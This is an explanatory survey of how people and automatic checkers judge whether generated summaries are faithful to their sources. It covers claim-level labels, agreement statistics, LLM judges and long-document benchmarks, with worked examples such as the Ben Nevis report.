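# Human evaluation of faithfulness in generated summaries where automatic checks fall short

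## Faithfulness, claims and the two ways of checking them

In automatic summarization, a computer program produces a short version of a longer text. Most current systems write new sentences instead of copying them from the source, which is the document or documents being summarized. A new sentence can misreport the source or add something that isn't in it, and it usually reads just as smoothly when it does. A summary is faithful when its source supports everything in it. Evaluators check this either with a program that compares the summary with the source or with people who read both. Programs are far cheaper, but researchers still measure them against human judgments, and much work on evaluation is about how to combine the two.

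Errors have become rarer but still occur. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found unsupported material in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries that neural systems of the time produced. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put the figure at about 6% of sentences for models as strong as GPT-5. The two studies counted different things in different documents, so their figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Even at a rate of 6% of sentences, a five-sentence summary would have roughly a one-in-four chance of containing at least one error if errors occurred independently.

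### Faithful and factual

Suppose a local newspaper prints this report:

> Three climbers from Leeds set out for the summit of Ben Nevis on Saturday. Two reached it that afternoon, after six hours in heavy snow. The third turned back with a knee injury.

A program summarizes it:

> Two climbers from Leeds reached the top of Ben Nevis on Saturday. The climb took them nine hours. Ben Nevis is the highest mountain in Britain.

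The report supports the opening sentence of the summary and contradicts the figure of nine hours. The sentence about the highest mountain is factual, meaning true in the world, but it isn't faithful, because the report neither supports nor contradicts it. Conversely, if the reporter got the day wrong, "on Saturday" is faithful to the report but false.

A claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or gives no grounds for it, so the claims about the nine hours and the highest mountain are both unsupported. Maynez and colleagues call misreported source material an intrinsic hallucination and added material an extrinsic one.

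Researchers disagree about whether true additions are a fault. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) classifies a summary with correct outside information as accurate but inconsistent, and counts it against the system. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they make a better summary. They had annotators check the unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and 34.7% were either faithful or unsupported but true. The journalists' own one-sentence summaries were no more faithful, since 76.9% contained something absent from the article. Those sentences had originally introduced the articles and often included facts that the body did not repeat, so a high rate of unsupported claims does not necessarily mean a high rate of false ones.

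The unit of judgment is the claim, a single statement that a person or program can judge on its own. A sentence may contain several. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small checking models, gives the example of a summary sentence saying that airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four claims, because the airlines' argument and the experts' disagreement each cover both weather and labor. In the source, a broadcast discussion, the airlines' critic concedes the point about weather and contests only labor. The source therefore doesn't support the claim that experts disagree about weather, and a single label for the whole sentence would not show which claim is wrong.

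### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker takes a source and a claim and returns a score. The evaluator sets a threshold, commonly 0.5, and treats claims that score above it as supported. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) surveys more than 40 studies of such methods. Most of the methods discussed below belong to four families.

Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. They are quick and need no training. But they score a copied sentence with one number changed far above an accurate paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

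Entailment models learn from pairs of sentences to predict whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Laban and colleagues score every source sentence against every summary sentence, keep the best score for each summary sentence and average the results. In their worked example, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposes the unfaithful sentence and lowers the summary's average to 0.67. The same kind of model missed that sentence when given the whole document and whole summary at once, and scored the summary 0.91. *Faithful by Design* (2026) still used the entailment approach, applying a small model to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. *MiniCheck* trained a related model on artificial examples of subtle errors and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

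Question-answering checkers turn the summary into questions and look for the answers in the source. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) masks a phrase in the summary, such as "nine hours", and generates a question that the phrase answers. A second model then answers the question from the source. If its answer is "six hours", the two answers don't match and the score falls.

An LLM judge is a large language model that an evaluator prompts for a verdict. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), the judge is given the article and the summary and told to return a reason and the shortest unsupported span, or "none". GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched existing human labels on 86 to 89% of summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14% of individual sentences, depending on the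 dataset.

How well each type of check performs depends a good deal on its implementation. In 2020, Durmus and colleagues found that question answering tracked human labels much better than entailment did, while Maynez and colleagues found the opposite.

### What a human judgment consists of

To judge a claim, an annotator reads the source, looks for relevant passages and assigns a label. The instructions must define what counts as support. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as a factual error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Annotators still have some discretion in deciding what the source "heavily implies".

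In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) split the evaluation into two stages. Annotators first read the summary without the source and say whether they can understand everything in it. The source is hidden at this stage because annotators who can see it tend to forgive an unclear "he" or "the band" by looking up who it must be. They then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the summary, by asking whether they could accurately put "according to the news article" in front of it. A summary fails if even one detail is slightly altered. Five annotators judge each item, and the majority label stands. Annotators don't judge whether the article itself is right, because Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

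Finding the evidence takes the most time, as Ding and colleagues observed among their annotators. How long it takes depends on the claim. A reader can reject the claim about nine hours with one phrase from the report, but must go through the whole report to reject the claim about the highest mountain, because no single passage proves that something is missing. This is easy when the report has three sentences and slow when it has 5,000 words, which helps explain why 73% of the 162 papers on long summaries that Krishna and colleagues surveyed included no human evaluation of long summaries.

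### Two senses of "cannot be verified automatically"

Automatic checkers sometimes misjudge a claim that the source settles. A careful reader of the Ben Nevis report can confirm that a third of the party failed to reach the summit, because three set out and two arrived. No sentence in the report states this, so a checker that depends on shared wording, or that scores one source sentence at a time, may well reject the claim. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found weaknesses of this sort in five leading checkers. Human labels can correct these errors because the source determines the right answer.

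In other cases, no one can settle the claim from the source alone. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wears a green jacket in 1963 and collects a sixth in 1986. The summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner receives the jacket see full support for this, while others see none. About 9% of the sentences in their collection needed such outside knowledge, and some others had two readings, only one of which the source supported. An annotator's label for an unsettled claim will depend on what that person happens to know or on what the guidelines allow. Adding annotators will show how opinion divides, but only a rule about outside knowledge will settle the label.

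A single claim can involve both difficulties. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but a checker that is poor at arithmetic might not recognise this. The reader also has to know already whether those three films make up the trilogy.

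### Kappa and balanced accuracy

Because annotators differ, evaluators report how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is rare, as "unsupported" usually is. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims, and each calls 90 supported and 10 unsupported. They agree on 84 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, so the observed agreement is 88%. Random labelling in the same proportions would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of claims. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. It is low because the annotators agreed on only 4 of the 16 claims that at least one of them marked unsupported. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle,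 Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a medical example with lower raw agreement but a much higher kappa. Two obstetricians agree on 85% of 20 fetal heart traces, but because both labels are common, chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average kappa over all pairs.

Balanced accuracy accounts for the same imbalance when checkers are scored. It is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a program that approves everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. A checker that gets 81 of the 90 supported claims and 6 of the 10 unsupported ones right has a lower ordinary accuracy, 87%, but a higher balanced accuracy of (90% + 60%) / 2, or 75%.

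Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but tend to make opposite errors. On one set of expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo was right on 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones. A smaller checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had the same balanced accuracy with those two figures nearly reversed.

### Two purposes of an evaluation

Which claims to check depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One purpose is to find the errors in particular summaries, as when a clinic wants to correct its notes before filing them. Another is to estimate a system's error rate, as when a developer compares two models.

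The checker just described is right on 90% of supported claims and 60% of unsupported ones. Given 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, it would flag 150, of which 60 would be real errors and 90 false alarms. People who read all 150 would find 60 errors, compared with about 15 in a random sample of the same size. Reading the flagged claims is therefore a better use of their time when the goal is to correct summaries, though 40 errors would remain in the claims nobody read.

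The flagged list is a misleading guide to the error rate. Forty percent of the claims on it are errors, and the checker flags 15% of all claims, but the true error rate is 10%. A checker that catches 90% of errors but passes only 60% of correct claims has the same balanced accuracy, yet it would flag 450 claims, or 45%. The random sample of 150 turns up few errors, but it gives an unbiased estimate, with a margin of about five percentage points either way. To estimate the rate, the evaluator must know each claim's chance of selection, but those chances need not be equal, so a sample can be designed both to find errors and to estimate their rate.

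Evaluations that combine programs and people go through the same steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Score each claim against the source with an automatic checker. Some evaluations go no further. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition whose organizers had an LLM judge check every claim in the submitted notes, with separate rates for hallucinated and contradicted claims.
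3. Choose the claims that people will check, according to the purpose.
4. Judge those claims by hand, with written rules for what counts as support.
5. Combine the human and automatic verdicts into a score. Krishna and colleagues take the share of supported claims in each summary and average over summaries. Counting each of its sentences as one claim, the Ben Nevis summary would get one third. Under the stricter rule that Godbole and Jia apply to whole responses, where one unsupported claim is enough to fail, it would get zero.

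## Claims that automatic checkers get wrong

Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can differ in both the kind of error they favour and the particular claims they flag. Godbole and Jia showed this in January 2025 by testing five checkers on a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people had already labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. They split one dataset into its four parts, which made 14 datasets in total. The claims came from summaries, answers to questions, and answers a model had written from retrieved documents. Two of the checkers were LLM judges (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), and three were smaller models from the MiniCheck series.

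The two best checkers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims at least one of the two flagged as unsupported, both flagged fewer than half on 5 of the 14 datasets and fewer than 65% on 9. The overlap was smaller where unsupported claims were rare, as they usually are. A developer who studies only the claims that one checker flags will therefore see only some of a system's errors. Accuracy was also lower on unsupported claims than on supported ones, by more than ten points on 9 of the 14 datasets.

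### Copied wording and paraphrase

These failures occur partly because the five checkers rely on shared wording, much as word-overlap measures do. For each claim, Godbole and Jia computed the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the source. This share can be misleading, as with the newspaper story about Ben Nevis. The claim "Three climbers from Leeds set out for the summit of Ben Nevis on Sunday" is wrong because they set out on Saturday, yet 12 of its 13 two-word sequences are in the story. "An injury kept one of the three off the summit" is correct and shares only one of its nine sequences with the story.

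The checkers were weakest when a claim's similarity in wording to the source was misleading. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most heavily from the source, and they tended to reject supported claims that shared little wording with it. Both errors favour systems that copy, so a summarizer that rewords its source accurately could score below one that copies whole sentences and occasionally changes a detail.

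A more direct test is to rewrite a summary without changing its meaning and see whether a checker gives both versions the same score, as it should. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways. These included using synonyms, simplifying sentences and turning statements into equivalent negatives, as when "the court rejected the appeal" becomes "the court did not allow the appeal". The scores of all six checkers changed to some degree. UniEval, which frames evaluation as question answering, failed on equivalent negatives in all three domains. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores changed very little overall, though it too had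 trouble with negatives in legal text. The researchers used an entailment model to confirm that the rewrites kept their meaning, but that model can also make mistakes, so GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some summaries.

### Evidence in distant parts of the source

Many checkers can process only a few hundred words at a time, so the evaluator splits a longer source into pieces, checks the claim against each one, and keeps the highest score. This fails when no single piece contains all the evidence. For example, the evidence for "One of the climbers from Leeds injured a knee" is split between the first sentence of the Ben Nevis story, which mentions Leeds, and the last, which mentions the injury.

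Godbole and Jia measured the effect of splitting sources by running the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice on the same sources, first whole and then in pieces of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With the pieces, it labeled claims as supported about 6% less often. Most of the change came from claims whose wording drew on more than one piece. On 8 of 11 datasets, over 10% of these claims flipped from supported to unsupported, while fewer than 5% flipped the other way.

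A checker that can read the whole source still has to connect the relevant passages. Mujahid and colleagues measured each summary sentence's average similarity to the sentences in its source, and found that automatic scores were less reliable when this average was high. For example, a statement that a government repeatedly ignored a prisoner's complaints may condense dozens of paragraphs, none of which proves it alone.

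### From claims to whole responses

When one unsupported claim is enough to fail a response, a checker's mistake on a single claim can make the verdict on the whole response wrong. One false alarm fails a faithful response, and a response with one error passes if the checker misses it.

Godbole and Jia found errors of both kinds on a set of dialogue summaries where all five checkers had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's error rate by 12.9 points when counting claims, and its worst underestimate when counting whole responses was 29.8 points. When counting responses, it also underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 18 points, while a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 21.

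Checkers did somewhat better at comparing systems. On eight datasets with output from at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. In these cases, the checker either reported a significant difference that the human labels did not show or missed one that they did. No checker ranked the worse system significantly ahead of the better one.

A modest set of human labels can correct much of the error in estimated rates of unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's threshold so that the checker flagged the same share of one system's claims as people had labelled unsupported, then applied that threshold to five other systems. On answers to web search questions, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse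 on all four datasets they tried.

### Novels and the people who had read them

Whole books are the hardest sources in this literature. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large human evaluation of faithfulness in book summaries. The researchers recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork and asked which recent books they had already read for pleasure, because paying people to read a novel just to check a summary would have cost too much. Famous novels were unsuitable because language models have probably been trained on them and on summaries of them. The study used 26 of the books the recruits had read, nearly all novels from 2023 or 2024, averaging 121,000 tokens.

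Five models summarized each book: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone. The researchers compared 100 of these claims with the summaries and found nothing added or distorted. Annotators, who had a searchable copy of the book, labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or "can't verify". They gave a reason for each label and, where they could, quotations. Judging all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and paid $200, or $40 a summary. The annotation cost about $5,200 in total, which did not cover the time spent reading the books.

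For two of the books, the researchers found a second reader. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of the 115 claims they both judged, with a kappa of 0.62. This is good agreement, but the sample is small and provides little evidence about the other 24 books. Annotators were also consistent over time. When 46 claims recurred with equivalent meaning in the first and last summaries they read, they labeled each claim the same way both times.

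Annotators rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 69 to 78% for the other models. They marked 0.4 to 4.1% of each model's claims "can't verify" and 7 to 17% partially supported. Some claims were hard to document even when the annotator had no doubt about them. One annotator said the proper citation for a claim about writing style "would be the whole book".

Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misreported an event. Another 11% concerned causes and effects, 11% were broad statements about the book, and the rest concerned characters' inner thoughts. In one summary, a character's father pressures him to join the family business, but in the novel the father bribes people to get his son the job he wants. Half of the claims took indirect reasoning to refute because no passage contradicted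 them outright. The book directly contradicted another 37%, and the rest depended on subjective judgment or on information from outside the book.

The researchers tested whether an LLM judge could replace the readers, using 723 claims, 69 of them unfaithful, about seven of the shorter books. They left out partially supported and unverifiable claims as too subjective. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful claims that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

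| Judge and evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims | F1 on faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 16.7 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five retrieved passages | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, annotators' quotations | 25.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 38.6 | 93.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 58.2 | 95.5 |

If precision and recall were equal in the best score, Claude 3 Opus would have caught about 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 29 faithful ones. Its 95.5 on faithful claims is barely above the 95.0 that a judge would score by approving everything. The annotators' quotations helped less than the full text, probably because they were short and often used "he" or "she" where the claim used a name. Claude 3 Opus had most trouble with claims about things other than the plot, claims that required common sense, and claims where it confused characters.

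### Newer models on long texts

Kim and colleagues' judges are now several generations old. Later tests of long fiction have moved towards matched pairs, in which one claim is true and the other differs in a small detail that makes it false. NoCha is a collection of 1,001 such pairs about recent novels. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so it cannot score well by approving everything. Annotators were asked to write false claims with some truth in them, according to the guidelines printed in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). The guidelines give the example of a false claim that a woman marries an art broker despite her romantic ties with another man. She does marry the broker, but before the other romance begins.

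*LongNovel* (2026) tested more recent models on 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, with sources of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half the summaries contained errors, some made by models and others deliberately added to summaries written by people. On the longest sources, balanced accuracy was 83% for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 74% for GPT-5.2 and 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 100 summaries had sources that long, so each figure has a margin of plus or minus seven to nine points. Compared with the shortest sources, accuracy was 8.5 points lower for Claude and 4.5 lower for GPT-5.2, but 4.5 higher for DeepSeek. These scores are for whole summaries and aren't comparable with the F1 of 58.2 for single claims, but the models still leave plenty of errors for people to find.

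The kind of error mattered more than the length. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of cases where a summary put events in the wrong order. False causes were also among the hardest errors for every model. In both cases, the events may all be in the source, and only the relation between them is wrong. A model was counted as successful only if it named the specific error, so it may have rejected some summaries for other reasons without being counted as successful.

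Models still flagged faithful summaries for changed wording or missing minor details, and sometimes proposed a "correction" identical to the original sentence. Checking short segments of the summary against the matching part of a 64,000-token source raised the stronger judge, GPT-5.2, from 81% to 83%, but lowered the weaker one, DeepSeek-v3, from 68% to 51%, which is close to guessing. The researchers attribute the fall to compounding errors, since one wrongly rejected segment was enough to fail a summary.

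*SciTrue* (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, on shorter evidence, asking it to judge scientific claims against tables and figures. The model reached an F1 of 86.3 and judged both claims in a matched pair correctly 74.4% of the time. The researchers had first computed a pair accuracy of 99.4%, then discovered that their program had used hidden information about which claims belonged together. On a related task, choosing between paired alternatives, the model scored 97.7. Telling which of two versions is right is evidently much easier than judging one version alone, and an evaluator who has only the summary can't make that comparison.

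### Hotel summaries and cited videos

Crude methods can work surprisingly well on short texts. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared automatic scores with the share of annotators who saw an error in each of 120 "highlights", brief advertisements that a language model writes from a hotel's description. Simple word overlap had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human judgments, where 1 would mean the same order. BERTScore, a measure based on a language model's representation of the words, reached 0.57, an older entailment model 0.08, and a newer one 0.67. Overlap probably works here because an invented attraction usually adds words that the description lacks, whereas a summary of a novel can be wrong while using only the novel's own names and events.

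The same study is often discouraging about LLM judges, but its evidence on them is weak. The researchers asked 124 crowdworkers to mark the erroneous words in 496 highlights, then gave the task to three models. GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, and o3-mini far fewer. However, only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and hotel experts found no error in 32 of the 60 marked passages they reviewed. Workers apparently marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each annotator group's about as much as the groups' marks overlapped with each other.

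More recent judges look much better in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026). The paper audits a search system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that answers questions and cites YouTube videos as evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast compared 11,943 claims with the transcripts and descriptions of the cited videos. One annotator labelled 101 of these claims and found 46 unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok missed seven. Each judge also flagged three to five claims that the annotator accepted. The judges agreed less with a second annotator, who labelled 102 other claims. Grok missed 14 that this annotator found unsupported, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator accepted.

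The sampling method limits what the low miss rates can show. The researchers balanced each sample between claims Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and claims it had flagged, although it flagged only 4 to 6% of claims overall. Nearly all the unsupported claims in the samples were therefore ones Gemini had already caught. The first annotator found no errors among the 50 accepted claims, but zero in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Across the more than 11,000 claims Gemini accepted, that rate would mean over 650 undetected errors, more than the total number of claims it flagged. The audit is good evidence that Gemini's flags are reliable, but it can't establish how many errors Gemini missed.

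The judges also disagreed about exaggeration. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 to 19% of claims, depending on the subject, and labelled most of those "overstated", meaning that they exaggerated the scope or certainty of what was said in the video. The other two judges flagged 4 to 7%, mostly for specific details that they couldn't find in the transcript. Some of those details were on screen. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the videos for a subsample of about 1,000 claims, roughly 125 moved from unsupported to supported.

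All three LLM judges were more likely to flag claims that shared few nouns with the video. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suggest that the search system makes more errors when it departs from the source's wording. They may be right, but a bias against paraphrase in the judges, like the one Godbole and Jia found, would produce the same pattern.

### Degrees of error

A checker may detect that something is wrong but not how wrong it is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with correct reference answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version contained more false details. In one series, the adoption of the Declaration of Independence moves from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781, and by the last version the colonies are leaving Spanish rule.

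A good checker's scores should fall steadily as the level of error rises, giving a correlation near −1. Six LLM judges that scored each answer as a whole had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, while methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one had correlations between −0.82 and −0.87. Better models don't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.3 had a correlation of −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it split the answers and an entailment model checked the parts.

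The experiments first appeared in 2025, and their judges are older than those in the video audit. The checkers compared each answer with a short reference answer, so they never had to search a long source for evidence. The study also did not test whether scores stay the same when the facts are unchanged. Gharsallah and colleagues cite work by Ramprasad and Wallace showing that empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise MiniCheck and AlignScore scores but affect LLM judges less.

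### Which weaknesses remain

The table below pairs the kinds of claim that are hard to check with results from 2026. These results cover only some current models, and the strongest of those models, Claude Fable 5, judged tables and figures, not long texts.

| Kind of claim | Why it is hard | Does the weakness persist in models tested in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording with one detail changed | Almost every word matches the source | Probably less for numbers: GPT-5.2 found 83% of wrong ones in *LongNovel* |
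| Heavy paraphrase | Few words match the source | Yes: recent judges still flagged faithful rewording in *LongNovel* |
| Equivalent negative | The meaning is the same but the form is reversed | Unknown: Mujahid and colleagues tested older checkers |
| Evidence in several places | No single passage supports the whole claim | Depends on the model: splitting the source hurt DeepSeek-v3 but not GPT-5.2 |
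| Order of events | Every event is in the source and only the sequence is wrong | Yes: GPT-5.2 identified 36% of such errors |
| Cause and effect | Both events are in the source but the link is not | Yes: among the hardest errors in *LongNovel* |
| Themes, style and characters' motives | The evidence may be the whole book | Unknown: Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 |
| Exaggeration | People and models draw the line in different places | Yes: GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as other judges, mostly for this reason |
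| Added specific detail | Showing that something is absent means searching the whole source | Unclear: Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found few misses, in samples that favoured detectable errors |
| Evidence in tables, figures or video | A checker that reads only text can't see it | Partly: Claude Fable 5 got 74% of matched pairs right |

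## Labels for claims that the source does not settle

Annotators with only two labels can disagree about the sentence on Jack Nicklaus and his six green jackets, however carefully they read. A golf follower will call it supported, and someone who has never watched the Masters will call it unsupported.

Ding and colleagues deal with this by adding labels. They object to guidelines like those of Rashkin and colleagues, which assume a "generic hearer", because real annotators differ in background and expertise. In VeriGray, their dataset of labelled summary sentences, the Nicklaus sentence is labelled "out-dependent", and the annotator attaches a link to the Wikipedia page on Augusta National Golf Club, which explains the jacket. Annotators don't have to know about golf or ignore what they know, because they only have to notice that the article leaves out the necessary information and find a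 page that supplies it.

### A decision tree for each sentence

Ding and colleagues write D for the source, E for outside knowledge and s for the summary sentence. D ⊨ s says that D entails s, meaning s must be true if everything in D is true. ¬s is the denial of s, and D ∪ E combines the source and outside knowledge. Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so annotators may assume that a trio is three people.

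The annotator first asks whether the sentence states a fact. A sentence that doesn't, such as "Would you like to learn more?", goes into a "no-fact" class. For other sentences, the annotator asks whether the source entails them and, if so, how directly. If the source doesn't entail a sentence, the annotator asks whether the source rules it out and whether outside evidence would complete the proof. If a sentence has two readings, the annotator answers these questions separately for each. If the readings end in different classes, the annotator records both classes and marks the sentence ambiguous.

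| Class | Condition | Example, judged against the Ben Nevis report |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | A trio from Leeds set out for the top of Ben Nevis on Saturday |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but the reader must infer some part of s | A third of the party failed to reach the summit |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s: the source rules s out | The climb took nine hours |
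| Dependent on outside knowledge | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s: the source alone doesn't prove s, but outside knowledge closes the gap | Ben Nevis is the highest mountain in Britain |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s: nothing in the source or outside it proves s, and the source doesn't rule it out | The climbers were students |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D put s in different classes | One climber turned back from the summit with a knee injury |

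The last example is supported if the climber turned back on the way up, and contradicted if the climber had already reached the top. In a real case from VeriGray, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but doesn't date the move, so the sentence is supported only if "in 2007" refers to the protests.

"Fabricated" doesn't mean false. It means that the annotator searched and found no proof, so an obscure but true detail can end up there.

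The class for outside knowledge also combines two kinds of claim. The Masters sentence interprets something in the article, while the sentence about Britain's highest mountain adds a fact that the Ben Nevis report does not mention. Outside knowledge alone proves the mountain claim, but the definition treats both alike. Many editors would keep the Masters sentence and cut the other. An evaluator who cares about the difference could ask annotators to record whether the outside evidence is sufficient alone or only in combination with the source.

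A summary may repeat as fact what a clearly identified source says in the article, but it must keep the uncertainty when the source is anonymous. It may be more cautious than the article but not more certain. The model's comments on its own summary are labeled no-fact.

### The labels and the judges in VeriGray

The dataset has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, including new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences, after training and a quiz on hard cases. They used Bing to search for outside evidence. To mark a sentence as dependent on outside knowledge, they had to link to a reliable page, such as an encyclopedia entry or a mainstream news report. To mark it unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the source and explain their reasoning. The other annotator then reviewed each sentence. Finally, five LLM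 judges labelled every sentence outside the two middle classes, and the annotators rechecked any label that a judge disagreed with. Because the judges skipped the middle classes, this check could move sentences into those classes but not out of them.

Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of sentences depended on outside knowledge. In an early version of their paper, fewer than 1% were ambiguous, and the judges' scores imply that roughly 15% of the remaining factual sentences were contradicting or fabricated, while the rest were supported. The share of unfaithful sentences ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 had only about 6%, but another 15% of its sentences fell in the middle classes, tying it with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest share of any model. For a strong summarizer, the treatment of unsettled sentences can therefore matter more than the number of plain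 errors.

LLM judges did moderately well when Ding and colleagues left out the middle classes and merged the others into faithful and unfaithful. In the early version, balanced accuracy was 78.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 75.4% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for the specialised checker MiniCheck 7B. When the judges had to name the exact class, all of them scored poorly on both middle classes. Ding and colleagues suspect that the judges lacked the outside knowledge and were insensitive to double meanings. The first explanation is a little hard to believe for the green jacket, which is surely in a large model's training data. A judge may instead have learned the fact so well that it doesn't detect that the article leaves it out.

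Ding and colleagues also designed a test with retrieval, in which the judge receives three passages from the web pages that the annotators had saved. This test is easier than real use because the annotators had collected those pages for the sentences that need them, while an evaluator with new summaries would have to search the open web.

### "Benign" and "questionable"

VeriGray's documents came from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset with a looser labeling scheme. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked suspect passages in 660 summaries by ten models. The dataset concentrates on articles whose summaries automatic checkers had disagreed about. An "unwanted" passage contradicts the source, or is neither supported by it nor true. A "benign" passage is missing from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would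 find it acceptable or welcome. A passage is "questionable" if different people might label it differently. Each summary gets the worst label of any passage in it.

Bao and colleagues found that annotators agreed less when the middle labels were included. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa, was 0.75 for the clear labels, 0.68 when "benign" counted as consistent with the source, and 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category. These figures are for labels assigned after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked independently, agreement could be as low as zero.

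Ding and colleagues argue that the two labels are too subjective to apply consistently. Annotators have to guess what readers would welcome to apply "benign", and what other annotators would say to apply "questionable". In one case, an article refers to the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every annotator accepted this, though someone would have to look up the date to confirm it. In another, the summary wrongly says that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with his two holes-in-one. The record was for the five holes-in-one that all players made that day. One of four annotators called this error benign and two called it questionable.

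Ding and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is. One of their corrections is doubtful. An article says that Turkey insists a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and the summary has Turkey claiming that the jet ignored warnings to leave *Syrian* airspace. All the original annotators saw an error. Ding and colleagues call the sentence ambiguous because of the word "its", but most readers would surely take "its" to mean Turkey's. Even with stricter definitions, annotators still have to decide which readings are plausible.

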